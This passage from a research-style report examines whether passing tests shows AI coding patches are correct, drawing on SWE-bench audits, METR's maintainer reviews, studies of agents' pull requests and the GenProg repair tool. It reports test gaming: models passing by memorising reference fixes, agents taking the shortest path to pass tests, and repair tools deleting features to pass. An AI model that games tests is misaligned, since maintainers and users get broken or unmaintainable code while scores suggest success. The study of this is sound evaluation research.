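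In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. OpenAI calls these wide tests. For example, a pull request to SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, resolved three issues in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A model can still pass such a test if it has memorized the original fix. On one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Training an agent on tasks like these rewards attempts that happen to match the human author's choice, even when other attempts solve the problem equally well.

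In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how many benchmark tasks have tests that would reject a reasonable fix. For each task, they asked two language models whether the tests would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who had read the task description but not the tests or the original fix. They flagged a task when both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail. This happened for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. To check the method's accuracy, they applied it to tasks that earlier evidence had already marked as faulty or sound, and it flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. These were fairly clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks may be lower.

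One flagged task comes from Django, where a form field for dates crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. The only requirement in the issue is that the field not crash, but the test passes only if the code returns exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, taken from the 30 best submissions to the benchmark. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and only 29% passed. The 61% is an upper bound on the share of valid patches, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. One of the loosened Pylint tests,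 for example, would accept a wrong file path as long as it contained the tool's name. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the rerun is not a fully independent check on their flags. But OpenAI's engineers, who reviewed tasks by hand, also found many tests that reject valid fixes.

These audits suggest that on many tasks a correct patch can fail the original tests, whereas *SWE-ABS* describes passing them as necessary, though not sufficient, for a patch to be correct.

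Fixing one error can make the other worse. Looser tests let more wrong patches through, while extra checks derived from the reference patch catch more of them but may also enforce more of the reference patch's accidental details. Both errors can occur in one benchmark. In its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found many tests that were too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. Comparing a patch's text with the reference patch would not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in text from the developers' own, and some of the 45 changed a different part of the program.

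A test reward can therefore depend on details that maintainers may not care about and leave out things they do care about. On the Django task, an agent gets no reward if its code returns the submitted date instead of "0-0-0". An agent loses no reward on the stdlib task for ignoring a function that the library already provides.

### When tests come close to a full specification

Tests define a task most completely when the program's behaviour must not change. The clearest case is a port, which translates a program into another programming language. The old program's output is the right answer for every input, so any input can serve as a test and nobody has to guess what the maintainers intended.

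Kling ported part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in about two weeks, using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The new version, about 25,000 lines long, had to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the old one. It passed 65,359 tests with no regressions. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and found their output identical.

Even so, Kling writes that the code is not idiomatic Rust (it does not use the language the way experienced Rust programmers would) and that the team can simplify a lot of it later. Some of the code is unidiomatic because it deliberately imitates internal patterns of the C++ version to produce identical output. The test results do not show that Kling put compatibility first and left the cleanup for later.

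A much larger port shows that even a huge set of tests only samples a program's behaviour. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes directing dozens of Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.) The existing tests contain more than a million checks, and the new version passed them all on six platforms before Sumner merged it. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

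One of them came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. The line is an assertion, which stops the program if some condition is false. Bun's Zig code always evaluates that condition, but the Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which doesn't run in the version that users receive. The condition contained a call that updated part of the development server, so the update stopped happening for users but still worked in the version that programmers use for debugging.

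Sumner reports that the new code feels very similar to the old code to his team, and that anyone who understood the original will understand the translation. A port takes its structure from the existing program, including most of the names and the division into functions, so people have already made most of the decisions that a reviewer would judge. An agent that fixes a bug or adds a feature has to make those decisions itself, and it cannot learn the correct behaviour from the old program when that behaviour is supposed to change.

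## Maintainers' verdicts on AI patches that pass the tests

METR has run two studies to estimate how often maintainers would reject AI patches that pass the tests. Both asked reviewers whether they would merge such patches. The reviewers were METR's own staff in the August 2025 study and maintainers in the March 2026 study. The newest model in either study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figures don't cover the newer agents that have since replaced those tested.

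### Fifteen patches from one agent

The first study tried to explain a surprise. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025, even though the models behind those tools did well on benchmarks. Perhaps the benchmarks' tests were giving the models full credit for unfinished work. (Newer models seem to have reversed the slowdown. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that its newer data suggest a material speed-up, although it no longer considers the trial's method reliable.)

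METR took 18 tasks from that trial, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a library that generates test data for Python programs. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the human author's tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 points. The reviewers then picked one run per task at random and had time to read 15 of the 18. Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge as submitted.

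| Problem | Runs that passed the tests (4) | Runs that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Major parts of the task lack adequate tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 75% | 89% (of the 9 that needed any) |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

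The two columns are similar except in the first row. The tests separated working code from broken code well, but the working code was about as badly documented and formatted as the broken code. All 15 patches had at least three of the five problems. One passing patch had a fault in its core functionality, which the tests are supposed to catch.

Some of these failures may come from the agent's instructions, which never mentioned documentation, for example. But the instructions did tell the agent to run any formatting and style checks the project had, and three of the four passing patches still had formatting or style problems.

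The reviewers estimated that a person would need at least 15 minutes to make each passing patch fit to merge, and 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes, so patches that passed the tests tended to need less work. But test results were a poor guide to how much work an individual patch needed. The reviewers estimated 20 minutes for a Hypothesis patch that failed two tests because it ignored data generators users had set up themselves, and 30 minutes for the stdlib `forEach` patch, though they had no complaint about its core functionality.

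METR warns against reading too much into these numbers. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and higher standards than much other software needs. The agent had only basic tools, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI patches. Only four patches had passed the tests. If 40% of test-passing patches were fit to merge, which is close to what the second study found, all four would still be rejected about one time in eight.

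### Blind review by maintainers

METR (2026) published a larger study in March that dealt with several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one from Sphinx, which generates documentation; and one from pytest, which runs Python tests. They reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, as they would in their normal work, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written a patch.

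The 296 patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models that Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good patches were failing the tests. The repairs were small, with reference patches that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first study.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference patches and accepted only 68% of them, or 32 patches.

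All the human reference patches passed the tests, as SWE-bench requires, and maintainers approved 68% of them. The headline of LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) could leave readers thinking that AI code passes more tests than human code, though the article itself reports both figures correctly.

Most of the rejected reference patches were probably near misses. Maintainers rated the reference patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR takes this as a sign that final acceptance depends partly on personal judgement. If maintainers reject a third of their project's own merged code on a second look, it would be unfair to expect them to accept 100% of AI patches.

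METR therefore divides every merge rate by 68%. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the reference patches pass the tests.

METR reports the gap between test scores and merge rates in two ways, which together imply that, on average across the five models, about 57.6% of patches passed the tests and about 22.7% both passed and had a maintainer's approval.

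- Without the adjustment, the gap is 57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9 percentage points.
- With the adjustment, the merge rate becomes 22.7 ÷ 0.68 = 33.4%, and the gap is 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 percentage points.

The AI patches that passed the tests matter more for training, because they would have earned a reward. Maintainers accepted about 39% of them (22.7 ÷ 57.6), compared with 68% of the reference patches. Adjusted for the reference patches' acceptance rate, the 39% becomes 58%. Maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the test-passing patches before the adjustment, or 42% after it, which METR rounds to "roughly half" in its summary. LeadDev writes that reviewers would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted results.

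The 68% is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published margins of error leave out this uncertainty. If the true figure were 54%, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24.2 points to about 16, which is still substantial. If it were 80%, the gap would grow to about 29 points.

### Why the maintainers said no

For each rejection, the maintainers named one main reason: the patch did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. A meaningful share of the rejections were for basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. So maintainers reject some passing patches for functional defects that better tests could have caught, not only for evolvability defects.

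The mix of reasons varied by model. METR also converted each model's results into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
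| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 then passed on nine more tasks than 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no increase in the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them, but maintainers rejected them for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4, and its progress was mostly in code quality. Maintainers would prefer this improvement to the one from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, even though the earlier one would raise a benchmark score more.

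GPT-5 did about as well on the tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but METR found it substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. So two agents with nearly equal test scores can differ a lot in how much of their work maintainers would accept.

The time horizons in the table are rough because METR had to extrapolate from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which vary little in length. METR is confident that tests overstate the horizon by a lot (roughly sevenfold for Sonnet 4.5), but not about the exact values.

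### Whether the gap was growing

The study found weak evidence that agents were improving faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If this difference is real, it would suggest that training was improving the wrong thing.

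The result also depends on a single model, GPT-5. When METR excluded it by keeping only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest, but in scikit-learn it narrowed by an estimated 12, with a large margin of error. Five models and four reviewers are too few to measure a trend well, and METR calls this evidence weak.

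### Objections to the comparison

The most important objection is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the reference patches are the final versions of human work after review. A human contributor who leaves out a comment or picks a clumsy method hears about it from a reviewer and tries again. The human contributors' first submissions might not have reached 68% either. METR says it was not comparing AI and humans under equal conditions.

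For training, this objection has less force, because a test reward usually scores the agent's first submission.

Other features of the study could also have made the patches look worse than they were. The maintainers worked on old versions of their projects, where the usual automatic checks no longer ran. In a live project, those checks would have flagged many style faults before a person saw the patch, and an agent could have fixed them. Some of the issues were years old, and a project's standards can change in that time, although this would affect the reference patches too.

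METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR had not chosen the 31 at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu found many tests that reject valid fixes, which is some reason to think the true rate could be near the higher end. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of all the failing patches, the adjusted gap would fall by about half, to 12 points. The comparison between 39% and 68% would not change, because it includes only patches that passed.

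Other choices favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. In the first study all four passing patches had inadequate tests, so this instruction may have prevented many rejections. METR also removed stray debugging files before review and told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made the maintainers less inclined to look for bugs.

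METR had good reason to blind its reviewers to whether a patch came from a person or an AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, an October 2026 survey of 239 practitioners, found that about 65% initially trust a pull request less when an AI has written it. It also cites research in which AI-generated code went through more rounds of review than human code. But METR does not claim that its blinding prevented maintainers from guessing. They knew that some of the patches came from people, they might have recognised a reference patch already in their project, and AI-written code has patterns that an experienced reader can spot. Any remaining bias against AI code would have widened the gap.

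Each maintainer also saw several solutions to the same issue, which might have made them stricter or more lenient over time. METR spread the patches over rounds, with each issue appearing at most once per round, and found no sign that decisions changed between rounds.

Simon Ritter, a Java expert at Azul interviewed by LeadDev, suggests that many of the rejections for poor quality just reflect the maintainer's opinion. The 68% baseline already allows for this to the extent that maintainers are equally picky about human and AI patches. But the adjusted gap still varied between projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was stricter.

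The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The models' test scores on those tasks were close to their scores on the whole benchmark, so the sample was not unusually hard. But maintainers of the other nine projects might have judged differently. One set of agent software produced all the patches, and its scores tend to be lower than those the model companies publish.

### Better prompting and newer models

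METR thinks it likely that better prompts and better agent software could resolve many of the remaining quality problems, such as failures to follow a project's standards. It does not think the gap reflects a fixed limit on what the models can do. This view is plausible, since an agent can follow many conventions once told about them. Better prompts and software would help less with an incomplete fix or a poor choice of method, which the agent has to notice by itself.

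Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, adds that progress may make the result obsolete. He thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months, The Decoder reports, so even a tenfold shortfall would disappear quickly. At that pace, a sevenfold shortfall would take 8 to 17 months to make up. By then, maintainers would accept a new model's work on tasks as long as those on which Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests. But the new model's test scores would also have risen, and could still overstate how much of its work maintainers would accept.

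There seems to be no published study in which maintainers blindly reviewed patches from 2026 models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build its 150 tasks and wrote down what a patch must do for them to merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Tests, automatic checks and language models then apply these criteria, so no maintainer reads the patches. A patch that violates any essential criterion gets zero, and other patches get a weighted score.

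In June 2026, the best model that Lu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The agents had received each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, so written rules were not enough to produce a full score. It is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to code quality, because the tasks are difficult and a patch that doesn't work also gets zero.

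One of the tasks comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and send all the program's warnings through it. Some warnings run over several lines. Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream, like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
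```

The user sees the same text either way, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to that stream too. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line of each warning will go to the new place. Under the criteria, this is a reason not to merge the patch, and a test of the program's current output could not detect it.

Scores on FrontierCode have risen fast. The Decoder reports 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, also released in June 2026, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. The public leaderboard now shows version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so later scores may not be comparable with these.

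Maintainers who know they are dealing with AI code also report progress, though not all of them are satisfied. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals, writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that within about a year AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. But Andrew Lamb, who works on the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, complained in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (December 2026) that he still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but treats a symptom rather than its cause, solves the wrong problem, or solves a problem nobody has. A benchmark like SWE-bench is unlikely to reveal the last two faults, because each of its tasks starts from a problem the maintainers had already decided to fix.

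## What happens to agents' pull requests in working projects

In a working project, nobody has confirmed in advance that the maintainers want the change an agent is making. A person usually chooses the task, directs the agent and may throw away several attempts before submitting one. Records of real pull requests show how agents' work fares, but the outcomes depend on these people's choices as well as the quality of the code.

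Most of the research on open-source projects uses one dataset, AIDev, so a flaw in it would affect all of those studies. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub up to August 1, 2025. Newer versions have since replaced all five agents.

### How often projects merge them

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, counted outcomes in AIDev's better-known projects. The projects merged 85.8% of the pull requests from Codex, 74.6% from Cursor, 71.3% from Claude Code, and about 55% from Devin and from Copilot. They also merged 82.6% of pull requests without an agent label, which the researchers treat as human work.

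These rates can't be used to rank the agents by code quality, because people give different agents different tasks. The rates also include every failure from an agent that opens its own pull requests, but leave out failed patches that a person inspects and discards before opening a pull request.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, removed one of these differences. They matched 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others needed no revision. Multiplying these rates shows that projects accepted about 46% of the Claude Code pull requests as first submitted, compared with 53%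 of the others.

That 7-point gap is much smaller than the one METR found between AI patches that passed the tests and human reference patches. This is probably partly because the developers could instruct the agent, correct its work and drop bad attempts, whereas METR's agents worked alone.

The tasks differed even though both groups had the same developers. About 25% of the agent's merged pull requests restructured code, compared with 15% of the human ones, and 19% added or changed tests, compared with 4.5%. The agent's were also more likely to have several purposes (40% against 12%). The agent's descriptions included "Generated with Claude Code", so a reviewer who disliked AI code could recognise it. The 7-point gap could reflect worse code, different tasks, prejudice or some mixture of these.

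Before merging, people often changed more than the agent's documentation and style. Bug fixes featured in 47.7% of the revisions, documentation in 29.0%, restructuring in 27.1% and style in 23.4%. (One revision could have several purposes.)

### Why projects turn them down

To find out why projects reject agents' work, Nakashima and colleagues read 654 pull requests that projects had closed without merging, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Two annotators read each discussion and chose one main reason. In 444 cases (67.9%), nobody had explained the decision. The table combines some of the researchers' 18 categories.

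| Main reason | Agents (545) | People (109) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| The project chose another solution | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Nobody was working on it any more | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Only an experiment or a trial run of automatic checks | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Out of date, unwanted or of no clear value | 2.6% | 8.3% |
| Too large | 1.5% | 0% |
| Poor design or needless complexity | 1.1% | 5.5% |
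| Bugs or broken compatibility | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Distrust of AI code | 0.2% | 0% |
| Other or ambiguous | 4.8% | 2.8% |

Some of these rejections don't reflect a reviewer's opinion. Devin accounts for 35 of the 41 inactive pull requests from agents, because it can close its own pull requests after a week without activity. In another case, a developer only wanted to see how Copilot would handle a task and never meant to merge the result.

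Clear complaints about the patch itself are rare. Among the 161 agent pull requests with an identifiable reason, 20 (12%) were too large, badly designed, too complex or faulty. For people, it was 7 out of 41 (17%), but these numbers are too small to show a real difference. Gousios and Wang also found few technical reasons when they studied human pull requests that projects never merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a higher share for agents from Peralta and colleagues, who judged that 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

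Someone who closes a pull request without explanation may have found the code poor, changed the plan or decided to let the agent try again. If a third of the unexplained rejections of agents' work were due to faults in the patch, such faults would account for about 27% of all rejections of agents' work, up from 4%.

Nakashima and colleagues also report seven reasons that appeared only for agents. One is "Not sure", their label for ambiguous comments. The other six are excessive size (8 cases), no added value (6), lack of access to necessary information (2), postponement (2), needless complexity (1) and distrust of AI code (1). The agent sample was five times as large as the human one, so rare reasons were more likely to appear in it. If people submitted oversized pull requests at the same rate as agents, a human sample of 109 would contain none about one time in five. The earlier studies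 of human patches found rejections for size, complexity and postponement.

Still, seven of the eight oversized pull requests came from Claude Code. Watanabe and colleagues had also found that Claude Code's pull requests tended to combine several purposes. The contributor of one oversized pull request apologised and promised to split it into smaller ones.

In the one case of open distrust out of 545, a project owner threatened to "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge" and created a label to do it. Prejudice may be more common than that, because a maintainer who distrusts AI code can close a pull request without saying so.

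### What reviewers write about

Review comments record objections to agents' code even when the project later merges it. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a small language model to sort 19,450 review comments from 3,177 agent pull requests in AIDev into 12 themes. The model's labels matched a human annotator's on 79% of a sample of 571 comments.

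The largest theme, at 38.5%, was functionality and logic. Restructuring and simplification made up 14%, documentation 11.4%, style 10.3%, and requests to undo or restore something 10%. Comments about tests made up a little over 5%. The functionality and logic theme also includes comments on the programmer's general approach and use of helper functions. Many of these concern code that works but that the reviewer would have written differently, so the 38.5% is not a measure of functional defects and isn't comparable to the 25% or so that Mäntylä and Lassenius found.

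Haider and Zimmermann then compared 2,035 pull requests that projects merged with 483 that they closed unmerged.

| Theme | Merged | Not merged |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, share of comments | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Style, share of comments | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Tests, share of comments | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| Pull requests mainly about documentation | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| Pull requests mainly about security | 3.1% | 5.6% |
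| Pull requests mainly about build settings | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Comments about documentation and style are more common on merged pull requests than on unmerged ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers spend time on such details once they believe the core logic is sound. Merge decisions alone would therefore understate how much documentation matters to reviewers.

The differences are small, though, and some may be due to chance, since there are 12 themes and no correction for multiple comparisons. Haider and Zimmermann also don't mention removing automatic reviewers' comments, so some comments may not be human opinions.

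### What follows a merge

Code can be merged without anyone examining it closely. Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review, according to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

Projects can merge faulty agent code even when it concerns security. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran a static analysis tool on 675 security-related pull requests from agents. The tool flagged at least one new weakness in 104 of them (15.4%), and projects merged many of the flagged patches. The most common weakness was a text-matching pattern that becomes extremely slow on certain inputs, which an attacker can use to make a service stop responding. A unit test with ordinary inputs would miss it. Some warnings from such tools are false alarms, and the study has no human comparison group.

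Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often merged work needed repair. They started with 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by humans, all from popular AIDev projects. For each one, they looked for a later pull request of type "fix" that the project merged within 30 days and that changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that nearly every pull request touches, such as change logs. Two of the researchers judged 50 of the resulting pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the other 4,716. A later pull request counted as a verified fix only if it repaired the specific change made in the earlier one. A researcher checked 60 of the model's positive verdicts and found that 54 were right.

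The comparison includes only merges from the period that agents and people shared, each with a full 30 days of follow-up. Of the 2,012 merges by agents, 3.68% needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 by people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is modest, about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

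A fix within a month usually indicates a functional defect. Developers rarely hurry to remove a duplicated function, and a later pull request that did so would probably be classified as refactoring rather than as a fix. The ratio of 1.62 is therefore little evidence about evolvability defects, and better tests might have caught many of the faults that needed these fixes.

Worse code is only one possible cause of the ratio. If projects review agents' work more lightly, they will miss more faults even when the submitted code is equally good. A project may also give agents different tasks than it gives people. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as another of similar size had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, which suggests that pull requests that are difficult to complete often need more work after they are merged.

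The agent that did the original work also wrote 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' work. People wrote 27.4%, and other agents wrote the rest. An agent here means a product, such as Devin, so the fix may have involved a different user or a newer model. These percentages cover only who wrote the fix, and a person may have found the bug and asked the agent to repair it. Among the three agents whose work had at least 40 verified fixes, Codex wrote 59% of the fixes to its own work, Devin 73% and Copilot 95%.

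Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret, because code that nobody modifies may be good or may be unused. Rahman and Shihab, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that programmers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that more of the modifications are corrections.

### The load on reviewers

Inside companies, the cost of weak patches can show up as extra review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at firms that adopted them with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet done so:

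effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Teams did not resolve significantly more issues in Jira, a task management system, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether issues had become larger, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

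Reviews took longer, attracted more comments and led to revisions more often. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, reports that the share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, rising 12 percentage points from 13%. The average pull request did not become significantly larger, so longer patches can't explain the extra requests. A possible explanation is that the patches needed more repair.

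Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026, and the results for finished work improved. Woodruff (2026), a software developer, reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that across the new sample of 655 firms, lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. The rise in resolved issues is at the edge of statistical significance, which makes the earlier finding of no significant rise less secure. Newer agents may have helped, but the set of firms also changed. Review remained slow, with the time from submission to approval up by 56.1%.

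Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the problems in the extra code. He adds that firms that pay to monitor their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts are a poor measure of serious failures.

The firm-level figures include both agents' and people's pull requests, so they cannot show whose work reviewers sent back. Stricter review rules could also produce the same pattern. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. That rule would have slowed reviews even if the patches' quality had stayed the same.

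Other data show a gap between writing code and finishing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, had together raised commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Review may explain part of the gap, but agents may also make smaller commits than people do.

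In open-source projects, review seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in AIDev before and after their projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But Awan found the same change among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so the cause is probably a wider trend, which could include unlabelled AI use.

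### What maintainers report

Maintainers can describe newer agents than the AIDev studies cover. De Icaza says that AI fixes have improved from plainly wrong to roughly right, and estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he now receives for SwiftTerm. Users who would once have reported a bug and waited now send a detailed patch. He is grateful for these patches and sees each one as evidence that a real user ran into a real problem. Lamb evidently gets a different mix, since he complained about AI patches for problems nobody has.

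Before de Icaza reads a patch closely, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and they regularly find design flaws or changes that would break other people's programs. He then sends the contributor suggestions or finishes the work himself. The quality of a merged patch in SwiftTerm may therefore come from the contributor, the contributor's agent, de Icaza's AI reviewers or de Icaza himself, and the merge record would not show what each contributed.

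De Icaza also recently submitted a small bug fix of his own to Godot, a video game engine, after his team had tested it in production. He disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its rules on AI contributions. Merge statistics would count this as a failure for an agent, although the decision did not depend on the quality of the code. If he had not disclosed the AI and Godot had merged the fix, it would have counted as a human success. He warns that such rules encourage people to hide their use of AI, which would also make comparisons between labelled and unlabelled pull requests less reliable.

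De Icaza likes these tools and pays for good ones, but he finds that many agents still have a habit of "taking the shortest path to make a test pass" without considering the rest of the library. He is only one maintainer, and his experience may not be typical.

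## What optimising against tests does to patches

Researchers were optimising patches against tests well before language models could program. In automated program repair, a tool takes a faulty program and its tests, tries many small changes, and keeps any patch that makes every test pass. Little else guides the search, so the results show what kinds of patches come from optimising against tests alone.

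The best-known of these tools, GenProg, imitates evolution:

1. It runs the tests and notes which lines of the program run when a test fails. The fault is probably in one of them.
2. It makes a batch of random patches that delete code in those places or insert code copied from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It runs the tests on every patch and gives each a score based on how many pass.
4. It combines and alters patches, favouring those with high scores, and repeats the process until one passes every test or time runs out.

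GenProg's creators reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the patches from GenProg and two similar tools.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | Had a patch that really passed the tests | Had a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
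| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Many reported fixes had not actually passed the tests, because some of the scripts that ran the tests checked only that the program had stopped without reporting an error and ignored its output. Most of the patches that did pass were also wrong. Of 110 passing patches from GenProg, 104 only removed functionality, by deleting code or making a function return early. Removing a misbehaving feature is a quick way to pass when no test checks that the feature still works. Some of the patches also opened security holes.

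Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, so it did at least as well as the more elaborate tools.

When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and reran it, it found no patches, perhaps because it couldn't construct most of the right changes. A language model can write almost any patch, so it doesn't have this limitation, but the tests its patches must pass may have the same gaps. Programmers write tests with other programmers in mind, and a programmer fixing a crash would rarely consider deleting the whole feature, so there may be no test to catch that.

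### Passing one set of tests and failing another

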